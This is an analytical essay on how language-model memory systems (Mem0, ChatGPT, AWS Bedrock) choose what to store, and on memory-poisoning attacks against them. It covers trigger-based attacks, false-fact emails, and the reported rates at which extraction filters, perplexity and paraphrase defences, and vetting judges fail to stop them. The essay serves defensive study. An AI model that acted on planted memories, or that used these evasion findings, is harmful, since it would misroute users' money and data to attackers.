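# Language models that decide what an assistant remembers: filter, target of attack, and the value of a second check

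## How a language model decides what an assistant remembers

A large language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, because the text in its context window (the text it can read at once) is gone when the conversation ends. In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who mentions being vegetarian and avoiding dairy, asks about dinner another day, and gets a suggestion of chicken. They argue that larger context windows only postpone the problem, because months of conversation will outgrow any window, and that even if everything fit, the one remark about diet would be buried under hours of talk about programming.

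Developers give assistants a long-term memory, which is a store outside the language model that holds short notes about the user and the user's work. Software copies some or all of these notes into the prompt of later conversations. In the products described below, a language model makes most of the decisions about what goes into the store. This *extraction model* reads an interaction and decides what to store, change or delete. A *candidate memory* is a short text that the extraction model has proposed but that has not yet reached the store.

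For example, a bookkeeper asks an assistant that can read her email to summarise the morning's messages. One message, from a sender she has never dealt with, gives a new contact address for her client Harlow Ltd, and the assistant includes this in its summary. The extraction model reads the exchange, identifies the client's address as useful for later, and proposes it as a candidate memory. The software saves it as a fact about Harlow, without recording who sent the email. Three weeks later, the bookkeeper asks the assistant to send Harlow an invoice. A search of the memory store finds the note, and the assistant sends the invoice to the address from the email.

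If the sender lied, this is *memory poisoning*, which means getting false or harmful content stored so that it affects later sessions. Much of the work on such attacks concerns *indirect prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a page, file or email it reads. *HackedGPT*, by the security company Tenable, treats this as a general weakness of language models, which take in outside text and their user's requests through the same channel. Attack text that tells the model what to do is a *directive payload*, while attack text that states a false fact or makes a polite request, like the Harlow email, is a *descriptive payload*. A check that looks for commands will find none in the Harlow email.

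### Three arrangements for writing a memory

The simplest arrangement is *tool-based writing*, in which the assistant that talks to the user also writes the memories by calling a memory tool. ChatGPT worked this way from the start. The programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print its system prompt (the developer's instructions that open every conversation) and found a tool named "bio" in it. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, Willison (2024) reports that the tool's description instructed the model to address a message to "bio" containing whatever it chose to remember, and that the text would then appear in future conversations. In November 2025, Tenable found the same tool, with the memories appended to the system prompt so that the model takes them into account before each response.

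The model that reads the email also controls the memory tool. If it is misled, it can write any text to memory at any time, and that text then accompanies every later conversation, relevant or not. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool can also update and delete entries, so a misled model can change or remove true memories too.

An *external manager* is a separate process that monitors the conversation and writes memories from it. Researchers most often examine Mem0, an open-source package from a company of the same name. In Mem0's sample code, the application first gets the assistant's reply, then sends the whole exchange to Mem0, whose own extraction model decides what to keep. The Harlow email can reach that model as raw text, if the application passes it along, or through the assistant's summary. The attacker no longer needs the assistant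 to call a tool, because the false address only has to appear somewhere in what the manager reads.

In the third arrangement, a model summarises each session after it ends. Chambers (2024), in *Solving LLM Amnesia*, presented this for Amazon Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for building assistants that use tools, as a remedy for models keeping no state. AWS's *Retain conversational context across multiple sessions using memory* describes the process. When the application ends the session or it has been idle too long, a model summarises it in the background, following a prompt template that the developer can replace. The service stores the summary under an identifier for that user, keeps it for up to 365 days, and loads the stored summaries into the user's next session.

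A misled summariser controls the entire account of that session, including what it leaves out. But AWS describes no step in which the summariser could rewrite the summaries of earlier sessions, so it does less damage to existing memories than ChatGPT's tool can.

Bedrock Agents is now called "Classic" and is closed to new customers. Its successor, AgentCore, extracts separate records and consolidates them, which makes it an external manager. Until June 2026, only the language model could fill in the labels on AgentCore's memory records, by inferring them from the text. Applications can now attach labels themselves, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports strictly consistent metadata for long-term memory* (2026) announced, and the values pass through extraction and consolidation unchanged. This change bears on the Harlow case because a label such as "from an outside email" is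 much more reliable when the mail software sets it than when a model guesses it from text that the attacker wrote.

### Mem0's pipeline in 2025

Chhikara and colleagues describe a design with two phases, each with its own call to a language model. In their experiments, both calls used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model.

The extraction phase starts when a new pair of messages arrives, $m_{t-1}$ and $m_t$, normally a user's message and the assistant's answer. The system adds a running summary $S$ of the whole conversation and the ten messages before the pair, so that the model can make sense of a remark like "the same as last time". The extraction model $\phi$ reads all of this and returns a set of candidate memories drawn from the new pair:

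$$\Omega = \phi(S, \text{recent messages}, m_{t-1}, m_t) = \{\omega_1, \dots, \omega_n\}$$

In the update phase the system takes the candidates one at a time. For each $\omega_i$ it retrieves the ten most similar memories in the store, comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that lie close together when texts are close in meaning). It shows these to the language model along with the candidate, and the model picks one of four operations:

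- ADD, if the store holds nothing equivalent. The candidate becomes a new memory.
- UPDATE, if the candidate adds to an existing memory. It replaces the old text, provided it contains more information.
- DELETE, if the candidate contradicts an existing memory. The old memory goes.
- NOOP, if the candidate is already known or irrelevant. Nothing changes.

Each of these tests compares the candidate with the store, checking whether it is similar, conflicts, adds something or is richer. None checks whether the candidate is true or who supplied it. Suppose the store already held Harlow's real address. The false address contradicts it, so the algorithm as Chhikara and colleagues print it removes the real one. The printed version does not then add the false address, so the bookkeeper would be left with no address. In practice the language model picks the operation, and if it classifies the email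 as a correction and picks UPDATE, the false address replaces the real one. Either way, the system discards an established fact because of a conflict that a suspicious human clerk might treat as a warning.

The same paper also describes a variant that stores memories as a graph of people, things and relations. When a new relation conflicts with an older one, this variant marks the older one as invalid but keeps it in the graph, so a later correction could restore it.

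### The change of April 2026

In April 2026 Mem0 dropped the second phase. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) says that comparing candidates with the store was slow and "was where context got destroyed", because overwrites sometimes erased key information and deletions removed things that mattered later. The new design makes one language-model call, which can only add memories. The company's example is a user who moves from New York to San Francisco. The old system would replace one city with the other, but the new one keeps both facts and can link "your old neighborhood" to New York. Extraction takes about half as long. Mem0 switched projects on its hosted platform to the new design automatically.

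The call still receives related memories, but only to avoid storing the same thing twice and to link new entries to old ones. The extraction model cannot update or delete a memory, though an application still can with an explicit command.

This helps in the Harlow case, but only to a limited extent. A misled model can no longer erase the true address, but it can still add a false one, and the system then has to choose between them at retrieval. Mem0 tells developers that ranking will bring up "the most relevant, current information" first, and the false address is more recent. Chhikara and colleagues (2025) likewise instructed their answering model to prefer the newest memory when memories contradict each other. Preferring the newest record can't distinguish a client's real change of address from an impostor's email, because both leave the same two records in the same order.

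Mem0's own scores show that this part of the system is weak even without an attacker. On BEAM, a benchmark of very long histories, Mem0 scored 35.7 out of 100 for resolving contradictions at one million tokens (word fragments used to measure text length) and 32.5 at ten million. At one million tokens, this was its lowest score across ten categories, compared with 88.3 for following the user's preferences.

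The second part of the change, which has had less notice and may matter more, is that the new system stores facts generated by the agent "with equal weight" to those from the user. The old system tended to keep what the user said and ignore what the assistant said. *The Field Guide to AI Memory*, published by another vendor, MemoryPlugin, quotes an earlier Mem0 prompt that said the model would be penalised if it included information from assistant or system messages. The change is sensible, because if an assistant says it has booked a flight for March 3, the user will expect it to remember. Recall of things the assistant had said rose from 46.4 to 98.2 on LongMemEval, another memory benchmark. But assistants often repeat what they have read. When the bookkeeper's assistant summarises her mail and repeats the false address, the new system can store that address as readily as if she had given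 it herself.

Mem0 keeps some record of the speaker and lets developers give separate extraction instructions for memories attributed to the assistant. This separates the assistant from the user, but not the assistant's own actions from the contents of an email it has relayed. An independent review of the open-source code from May 2026, also titled *Mem0*, concluded that no one can reconstruct from the default records which passage of which message produced a given memory. Developers can label memories with the data source, which Mem0 suggests for filtering, but they have to remember to do it.

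### What ChatGPT does now

ChatGPT has moved away from purely tool-based memory writing. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, describes a background process that reads across many chats and synthesises a memory from them. A first version had supplemented the saved memories since April 2025, and the new one can work without them. OpenAI released it first to paying users in the United States and planned to extend it to free accounts over the following weeks. The older list of individual entries remains as "legacy" saved memories, and users can switch back to it where the option is available. ChatGPT's memory now has more in common with an external manager than with the "bio" tool of 2024, although the chat model and the memory process belong to the same product.

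OpenAI's current help article, *Memory in ChatGPT*, says that memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. So an email can reach an assistant's memory, as in the Harlow example, through a documented feature. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and a "Sources" view under a response can point to the chat, file or email behind it. OpenAI cautions that this view may not show every factor and that the summary may omit details. Users can still see more than saved memories offered at first, since those "aren't linked to specific conversations", according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*.

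Users explicitly requested few of the memories that ChatGPT saved, according to two studies of donated data. Dash and colleagues looked at 2,050 entries that the "bio" tool had written for real users and found an explicit request behind only 4% of them. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, used chats from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and also put the share of unrequested entries above 95%. Both teams searched users' messages for words like "remember" or "save", so they will have missed requests in other words, but they would have to have missed a great many to change the result. Zaman and Hoque collected their data in February 2026, before the new system, so these figures describe the old tool. One OpenAI help page, *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, describes saved memories as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to keep. OpenAI's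 newer help article is closer to the evidence, adding that ChatGPT may save what it finds useful.

### A filter for usefulness

An extraction model is a filter in the sense that it stores only a small part of what it reads. It works in three ways, each of which affects an attacker's text differently.

The language model doesn't save most of the text it reads. In the conversations that Dash and colleagues studied, all of which had produced at least one memory, about one turn in eleven triggered a write. The model may well leave out an attacker's text too if it doesn't look worth keeping. Experiments are needed to measure how often that happens.

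The model also splits conversations into separate facts. Mem0 stores each extracted fact as an independent record. *How Agent Memory works*, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes a rival external manager in which the model also breaks a conversation into standalone pieces. This helps with search, but it can separate a claim from its context, such as the name of the person who made it or a remark that it needed confirming.

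The model also rewrites what it stores. In Mem0's own illustration, "Let's use Postgres for this project" becomes "Project decision: use Postgres". That is a harmless improvement, but it turns a proposal into a decision. Zaman and Hoque found harmful cases, in which passing symptoms that users had mentioned in a chat were recorded as lasting diagnostic traits. Such cases are not the rule, at least in ChatGPT, where Dash and colleagues judged 84% of the entries to be directly grounded in what the user had said. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a way for memory to fail without an attacker, since a summariser that is authorised to write can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. According to MemoryPlugin, Mem0's prompts direct the model to extract the content of pasted documents and leave out the act of sharing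 it. Applied to an email, this turns "a stranger wrote that Harlow has moved" into "Harlow has moved".

An attacker's hidden command may be lost when the model rewrites text as a fact about the user, but a false fact is already in that form, and rewriting makes it look cleaner.

The extraction step is working as designed, because its developers built it to save useful information. OpenAI judges its memory by whether it carries useful context forward, respects preferences and stays current. Mem0 tells developers to store preferences, decisions, account facts, goals and feedback, and reports how many questions the system can answer afterwards. By these standards, failing to store a client's new address would be a defect. For Lin and colleagues, the central security question in the writing phase is whether the system authenticates the source of what it writes or accepts outside content as if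 the user had endorsed it.

One could add such a rule to the extraction model's instructions. OpenAI has tried something similar for privacy by training ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asks. Dash and colleagues still found that 7% of the entries contained data in categories that European law specially protects, mostly about health. That figure is uncertain because they counted with a language model whose labels matched human ones only 73% of the time. But it suggests that a model used mainly to find useful information does not reliably apply a second criterion at the same time.

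### Where a vetting judge would stand

Alternatively, a second language-model call can apply the second criterion. This call, a *vetting judge*, admits or rejects a candidate memory. It runs after extraction and before storage, when the extraction model has proposed "Harlow's contact address is such-and-such" but the system has not yet stored it. With tool-based writing, it would run between the model's call to the memory tool and the write. With session summaries, it would have to accept or reject the whole summary, or first split it into claims.

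Earlier systems have put a second step at this point. Mem0's update phase made a new language-model call on every candidate memory, but it would have accepted the Harlow note because it checked only how the note related to the memories already stored. InfoQ (2026) reports that Cloudflare's verifier runs eight checks on the extracted memories before the system classifies and stores them. A summary of Cloudflare's design on sysdesign-wiki lists the checks, which include whether the memory names the right person or object, gets the time right, is complete, and infers only what the conversation supports. All eight compare the memory with the transcript. They would catch an address that the extraction model had garbled, but they would miss the false address in the Harlow note because it matches the transcript.

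Here, a vetting judge must decide whether a candidate memory is credible and worth keeping, and its decision depends on what it reads. If it reads only the candidate, it gets an ordinary sentence about a client, with no sign that the address came from a stranger's email. Including the conversation can reveal that source, but it also exposes the judge to the attacker's text.

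## Experiments on what the extraction step filters out

An extraction model leaves out most of what it reads, and that will include some attacks. Nobody designed extraction as a security measure, so any protection it gives is accidental. The amount of protection affects how useful a vetting judge can be, because the judge can only help with attacks that the extraction model lets through.

### Attacks designed for stores without a filter

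The best-known early attacks on memory left out the extraction step. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang et al., 2024) assumed an attacker who could write directly to the database. The attack pairs harmful content with a *trigger*, a short string of words that an algorithm selects so that any text containing it maps to a small, separate region of the embedding space. Later requests that contain the trigger retrieve the planted record, and other requests mostly do not.

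*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that does not require direct access to the agent's memory. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one memory for all its users. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent to reason from one thing to another, for example from one patient's records to a different patient's, and the agent saves this reasoning as a record of past work. Over several rounds the attacker gradually removes this guidance, until the records pair an innocent question with the wrong reasoning. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves these records as worked examples and copies them.

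Dong and colleagues report an average injection rate of 98.2% for their attack, MINJA, and their agents then followed the malicious reasoning on 76.8% of test questions. They counted an injection as successful once the agent produced the malicious reasoning, whereas an *injection rate* is normally the share of attempts that put the attacker's intended memory in the store. Two of their three agents stored every record automatically, and the third, a shopping agent, stored the tasks it had completed correctly. The 98.2% is therefore almost no evidence of how well a filter would work. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) also describes the original evaluation as largely idealised. Some of MINJA's own results support this description. On one set of hospital records, its success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of harmless queries rose from 25 to 100.

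### The same attacks behind a filter

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested both attacks against memory systems that select and rewrite what they store. (Gao and colleagues gave the same name to an unrelated benchmark that year.) They built a personal assistant, a medical agent and a financial agent, and gave each 2,000 harmless memories. They compared a store that keeps text verbatim with three systems (Mem0, LangMem and A-Mem) in which a language model processes the conversation first. By default, the attacker had one message to plant one memory. For attacks with a trigger, an injection counted as successful only if both the trigger and the harmful content, or payload, reached the store.

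The table gives injection rates for the verbatim store and for Mem0, including rates for a new attack that the same team designed to get past extraction.

| What the attacker sent | Verbatim store, all agents | Mem0, personal | Mem0, medical | Mem0, financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| MINJA | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| The payload alone, with no trigger | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
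| The MemPoison attack | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The older attacks did even worse when measured end to end, by the share of test questions on which the agent's answer followed the payload. With verbatim storage, AgentPoison succeeded on 72%, 51% and 43% of questions for the three agents. With Mem0, it succeeded on 2% for the personal assistant and none for the other two. The other systems were less consistent about what they stored. For example, LangMem kept 98% of MINJA's attempts on the financial agent, but the agent then followed only 1% of them. The highest end-to-end success rate for either older attack with any of the three systems was 31%.

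The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size, because the comparison disadvantages the older attacks. Wang and colleagues were promoting a competing attack, and they had to adapt AgentPoison to work through conversation, which it wasn't designed to do. MINJA originally used ten or fifteen attack questions for each target. In this test, its success rate on the medical agent was only 6% even with verbatim storage, so the adapted version may have been weak.

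Wang and colleagues give three reasons why AgentPoison fails:

- The extraction model drops the trigger, because it looks like noise with no bearing on the rest of the message.
- The model keeps both parts but stores them as separate facts. A request that contains the trigger then retrieves the entry with the trigger, and the payload stays where it is.
- The model rewords the trigger. Even a slight change can break the match between the stored memory and a later request.

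MINJA has a similar problem because it depends on a chain of reasoning, and the extraction model may leave out some of the steps or scatter them over several entries.

The same is probably true of *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent attack that needs a single interaction. The attacker combines text that covers a topic broadly with an optimised string that pushes the model towards a fixed output. On MemoryOS, a system that keeps conversation text, the agent retrieved the planted record for 46.5% of later questions on the topic and gave the attacker's output for 35.6%. On MemGPT, it gave the attacker's output for 18.1%. Tian and colleagues say that they designed the attack mainly for systems that store the original text, and they leave systems that rewrite heavily to future work. An extraction model would probably drop the optimised string first, because the string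 has no meaning to preserve.

All of these failures damage the attack's mechanism but leave its false content intact. In the third row of the table, the payload appears without that mechanism. Mem0 stored it almost every time, and A-Mem and LangMem stored it nearly as often, at rates between 0.87 and 1.00. Wang and colleagues were testing attacks that rely on a trigger, and they included this row as a baseline. By their measure it failed completely, because the payload had no trigger to match and no test question ever retrieved it.

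The sender of the Harlow email doesn't need one, because the bookkeeper's ordinary request will retrieve the false address. For this kind of memory poisoning, the baseline result matters more than the others in the table.

### Why a coherent statement gets through

The MemPoison attack keeps the trigger phrase but makes it name the thing that the claim is about. An extraction model stores separate facts, so it can drop or separate an odd phrase and an unrelated claim that follows it. When the phrase names the claim's subject, the two form a single fact, and removing the phrase would leave the claim without a subject.

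The attack also makes the trigger look like a name. A model that rewrites "Harlow has moved its accounts department" can change nearly every word, but it has to keep "Harlow" for the note to be about the same company. When Wang and colleagues tried triggers that did not resemble names, the extraction model often treated them as unconnected words and edited them, for instance by adding conjunctions.

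The attack succeeded end to end on 95%, 94% and 91% of the test questions for the three agents when they used Mem0. It did nearly as well with A-Mem and succeeded on 77% to 83% of the questions with LangMem. Wang and colleagues had tuned the trigger only on the personal assistant's data, so it did not require knowledge of the medical or financial material.

They then removed the attack's features one at a time, using Mem0. Without the link in meaning between trigger and payload, the injection rate fell to 0.50, 0.58 and 0.49 for the three agents, and end-to-end success fell to zero for all of them. The attack failed even when both trigger and payload reached the store, most likely because the model had stored them as separate memories. When the trigger no longer resembled a name, the injection rate stayed between 0.82 and 0.92, but success dropped to between 36% and 68% because the model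 reworded the trigger more often.

The remaining two parts of the attack tune the trigger for retrieval. Removing either one hardly affected storage, which stayed at 0.92 or above, but cut the attack's success rate to between 21% and 75%. So the optimisation mostly helps to retrieve the memory. Getting it stored largely takes a well-formed sentence about something with a name, which requires no special skill to write.

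Wang and colleagues also tried two defences. One measured the *perplexity* of each candidate memory, which is how poorly a language model predicts the text, and discarded candidates above a threshold. This works well against gibberish, and at the strictest threshold AgentPoison never succeeded, but the MemPoison attack still succeeded 40% of the time. The filter also discarded harmless memories, and the share of ordinary questions the agent answered correctly fell from 86% at the loosest threshold to 71% at the strictest.

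The other defence had a language model paraphrase each candidate memory before storage and each request before retrieval. With four paraphrasing models, AgentPoison again never succeeded, but MemPoison succeeded 77% to 89% of the time. This suggests that adding a second model is not enough by itself. The paraphraser sits where a vetting judge would, but it repeats the kind of rewriting that had already failed to stop MemPoison, and it preserves names for the same reason the extraction step does.

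These defence results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. AgentPoison succeeded 39% of the time under the loosest perplexity filter, far more often than it had with Mem0 and no defence, so the set-up in the defence experiments was probably easier to attack.

Once the planted memory was in the store, the attack still worked at least 90% of the time after forty rounds of harmless conversation, during which the system merged, updated or forgot memories. The attack's main practical limit is that the trigger must appear in a later request. Wang and colleagues suggest that it could come from a document the assistant is reading, or that the attacker could pick a phrase the victim is likely to use. Storage was also far less reliable with some models when the team tried the attack on Hermes Agent, a popular open-source assistant.

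### False facts sent by email

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested GhostWriter, an attack much closer to the Harlow case. It reaches an office assistant through emails and calendar invitations, and the attacker has no access to the assistant or its memory. One of the paper's examples, an email saying that a colleague's address has changed, works the same way as the Harlow email.

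Torres and colleagues wrote sixteen scenarios and ran each five times on five memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) with four language models. Each assistant started with memories of a simulated working week made up of 32 emails and calendar events. The scenarios came in a directive and a descriptive version, and the researchers concentrate on the descriptive one.

On average, the assistants stored about 98% of the attacks and later acted on about 60%. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, the two systems that Torres and colleagues single out for transforming content before saving it, stored less than 100%. If the other three stored everything, these two must have averaged about 95%, which means they would stop only roughly one false email in twenty.

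Transformation also reduced retrieval. With two of the models, Gemini and Llama, retrieval rates for Mem0 and ExpeL fell as low as 57% and 65%. Torres and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate rewriting, which left memories that no longer matched the user's request. Inaccurate rewriting is a poor defense to rely on, because it would presumably lose true memories too, and a better extraction model would remove the protection.

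ExpeL's assistants were the least likely to act on what they had stored, at 28% to 63% depending on the model. ExpeL keeps records of past attempts at tasks, which the assistant treats more as examples to learn from than as facts. The attacker's wording also mattered here, and descriptive payloads did much worse when the aim was to make the assistant exceed its permissions, such as by sending mail without the user's review. An assistant can easily ignore a polite suggestion that conflicts with a rule, but a changed address usually conflicts with nothing unless the store already holds the old one. Torres and colleagues also propose a defence that checks memories before storage and again at retrieval.

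### A larger gap in MemoryDojo

Extraction appears more effective in the most recent comparison, *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), than in earlier ones. Yang and colleagues had an agent carry out long series of tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. They added attack text to the result of one tool call in the first session and looked for it in memory. Mem0 had stored at least part of it in 60.75% of runs, compared with 98% to 99% for A-Mem, Graphiti, Letta and Memora. This measure can overstate the attacker's success because it counts fragments that keep only part of the meaning. Yang and colleagues suggest that Mem0 stored the text less often because a language model extracts facts from the session and may lose some detail.

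In longer series that mixed all four kinds of work, Mem0 stored fewer than half of the attacks. Filling its memory beforehand with about fifty sessions of harmless conversation had little effect on how many it stored, but made planted memories harder to retrieve later.

But the protection shrank when Yang and colleagues had another language model revise the attack text using a description of the memory system and feedback from trial runs. Mem0's rate rose to 77.42%, and the share of runs in which the agent later did what the attacker wanted at least once rose from 14.52% to 39.78%.

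Mem0 dropped about two attacks in five here but stored nearly all of the GhostWriter emails, plausibly because the attacks took different forms. Torres and colleagues sent whole messages about a new contact or procedure, which is what an office assistant should remember. Yang and colleagues attached their text to a tool result that the agent was using for something else, and Mem0 then had to extract it from the record of an entire session. The two teams also used different models and counted success differently, so this explanation is a guess. It fits the AgentPoison results, however, where the extraction model also dropped text that had little to do with its surroundings.

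### What the model has orders to keep

So far the memory system has varied and its instructions have stayed in the background. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a different team from the one that studied ChatGPT's saved entries, bring out how much those instructions matter. They distinguish four *write channels*, or ways for content to reach long-term memory:

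- **Explicit instruction.** Text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent does.
- **Standing policy.** The system prompt tells the agent to save whatever is relevant or important, and the agent judges what qualifies.
- **Compaction.** The system condenses a long conversation into a summary, as when a session ends.
- **Experience turned into procedure.** The agent finishes a task and writes up the steps as a reusable skill.

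The Harlow email would normally enter through the standing policy. Dash, Ge and colleagues wrote 3,240 test cases for these channels and ran them on OpenClaw and Hermes, two open-source assistants that save their own memories. Both used the language model GPT-OSS-120B with default settings. The table shows the injection rates.

| Attack | Write channel | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open command to remember something | Explicit instruction | 18.25% | 42.67% |
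| Command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | Explicit instruction | 67.89% | 76.00% |
| Claim repeated until it looks important | Compaction | 45.10% | 85.17% |
| False fact with no command | Standing policy | 8.33% | 64.50% |
| Invented record of a past success | Standing policy | 31.67% | 73.33% |
| Harmful step in a reusable skill | Experience turned into procedure | Not applicable | 58.33% |

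The fourth row shows that a plausible false fact does not always get through. OpenClaw stored only one in twelve, while Hermes stored nearly two in three with the same model, so the difference must come from the design around the model. Dash, Ge and colleagues attribute it mainly to Hermes's much more permissive retention policy.

The difference grows after storage. Hermes loads its memories into every new session, while OpenClaw searches them only when the agent decides to. Of the false facts each assistant stored, 42.12% affected a later response in Hermes and 5.93% in OpenClaw. Multiplying these by the storage rates gives an end-to-end success rate of about 27% for Hermes and 0.5% for OpenClaw.

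The danger may be greater in real use than these figures suggest. For email, Slack and web browsing, the test put the attack in a labelled block and told the agent to treat it as untrusted outside data, a warning many assistants don't get. The results also come from a single model. Still, they show that a strict retention policy can keep out even a well-written false fact. It does this by keeping less of everything, including the true facts that make memory useful. Dash, Ge and colleagues note that agents that write and retrieve memories more freely to do better on long tasks are also easier to poison.

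Accidental protection therefore depends on how closely an attack resembles the information the system is designed to keep. Extraction tends to remove badly formed attacks, such as a meaningless trigger or an instruction unrelated to its surroundings. But it will usually store a clear statement about a client's new address, because that has the form of a useful memory.

A detector that looks for injected instructions does not fill this gap. Dash, Ge and colleagues tried four existing detectors on the incoming text. The best, PromptArmor, used a model with 70 billion parameters and caught 84.44% of attacks with recognisable warning signs, such as commands or repeated claims. It caught only 42.50% of attacks that read like ordinary content, and false facts written this way are also the most likely to survive extraction. Adapting PromptArmor to memory poisoning did not help.

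## What a second check can add in principle

A false memory reaches the store only if the extraction model proposes it and the vetting judge then admits it:

$$P(\text{stored}) = P(\text{extractor passes}) \times P(\text{judge passes} \mid \text{extractor passed})$$

The second factor covers only the texts that got past the extraction model. A judge may admit a much larger share of these than of attacks in general, because the extraction model has already dropped the clumsy ones.

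Suppose each check alone passes 20% of attack texts. If the two are independent, 20% of 20%, or 4%, get through both. If both pass the same texts, the judge admits everything it receives and the rate stays at 20%. The correlation φ describes the cases in between. It is 0 when two yes-or-no outcomes are independent and 1 when they always match. Two checks with the same pass rate $p$ together let through a share $p^2 + \varphi p(1-p)$ of attack texts. The middle row of the table uses φ = 0.39, which one study found for errors by pairs of language models.

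| How the checks' failures relate | Judge admits, of what reaches it | Stored per try | Stored at least once in 20 independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 4% | 56% |
| φ = 0.39 | 51% | 10% | 88% |
| Same cases | 100% | 20% | 99% |

The last column treats the twenty tries as independent, which overstates the attacker's chances if all twenty emails are identical, since the models will mostly treat the same text the same way. Rewording the email each time brings the tries closer to independent. With independent tries, an attacker needs five on average to beat one check and 25 to beat two independent checks, so the judge makes the attack more laborious but doesn't rule it out.

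The 20% pass rate is also far too low for the attacks that matter most here. Assistants stored about 98% of the false facts that Torres and colleagues sent by email. If the extraction model passes 98% and the judge alone would admit 20%, between 18% and 20% reach the store, however correlated the two checks are. If the judge applies the extraction model's standard and also admits 98%, at least 96% reach the store. The share of well-written false facts that gets stored therefore depends almost entirely on the judge's standard and very little on the overlap between the two checks.

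### How often language models err together

Overlap in errors does matter when the extraction model stops a fair share of attacks, and language models' errors overlap a good deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did pairs of accurate models, even after the analysis allowed for shared makers and designs, so using a top model from a second company may not add much independence. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

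Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. Each grader overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. A vetting judge could approve an extraction model's mistakes in the same way.

A judge can be wrong about a poisoned memory only by accepting it, so how often two models fail on the same case matters more than which wrong answer they share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if they had been independent.

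Using models from different families barely reduced the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.39 across families and about 0.44 within them. The most correlated pair was one Anthropic model and one Google model. Rewording the prompt made no difference to the correlation, and having the models reason step by step raised it slightly.

Kohli's panel decided by majority, whereas a vetting judge has a veto, and the same models catch more errors when each has a veto. Each of the nine models was wrong on 28% to 36% of the 1,000 pairs, but all nine were wrong on only 51. Correlated errors therefore reduce the benefit of another check but don't eliminate it. However, every extra veto can also reject true memories.

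In a chain of vetoes, a false memory gets in exactly when every check fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured such joint failures for 67 models from 21 providers. On one set of mathematics problems, all 67 failed together 5.2% of the time, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs, though the estimate rests on just 17 problems. Pass rates and pairwise correlations determine the joint failure rate for two checks but not for three or more, so a developer who keeps adding judges may gain less than the pairwise figures suggest.

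*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) helps to explain why second opinions add less than expected. When a model answered the same estimation question repeatedly, its answers scattered almost independently around their average. But different models' average errors on the same question correlated at about 0.65. Averaging more answers therefore reduces the scatter but not the shared error.

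Nobody wrote these benchmark questions to fool a memory system, whereas an attacker can search for texts that both checks get wrong, so the correlation on real attacks could well be higher than 0.39. It could also be lower if the two checks work differently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on models that write and test software, reports that combining different models brought less than half the gain that independence would predict. It also cites theoretical work in which well-chosen differences in method can do better.

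### What the judge reads

A judge that reads only the candidate memory cannot detect that a stranger supplied the Harlow address. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that checking the wording cannot recover *provenance*, the record of where information came from, once an earlier step has discarded it.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, tested how well a language model can detect malicious memories from their wording alone. The memories had lost the signs of their outside origin, for instance because the agent had summarised a web page in its own words. The model scored each memory from 0 to 100 for maliciousness when the agent used it, not when the agent stored it, and Louck varied the score at which the system blocked the resulting action. Any threshold that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action. Of the thresholds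 that blocked no legitimate action, the strictest still let 25.9% of attacks succeed.

Louck concludes that no threshold separates the malicious memories from the legitimate ones, because both read as benign. No threshold separates them completely, but this conclusion understates how useful the judge is. At the loosest threshold 55.6% of attacks succeeded, and the judge more than halved that figure without blocking any legitimate actions, although there were only 27 of them. The wording of a memory therefore carries some information even after cleaning.

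Telling the judge to consider a memory's source does little if its input doesn't show where the memory came from. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had a model infer from a memory's text whether the memory had the authority to support an action. A strict version blocked every legitimate task, and a permissive version let through 98.4% of attacks. They also tried filtering memories for signs of their source after an ordinary summariser had written them. Attacks succeeded 87% of the time in one synthetic test and 100% in another, with or without this filter. The summariser had made outside material look like user history, so the filter had no signs of the original source to detect.

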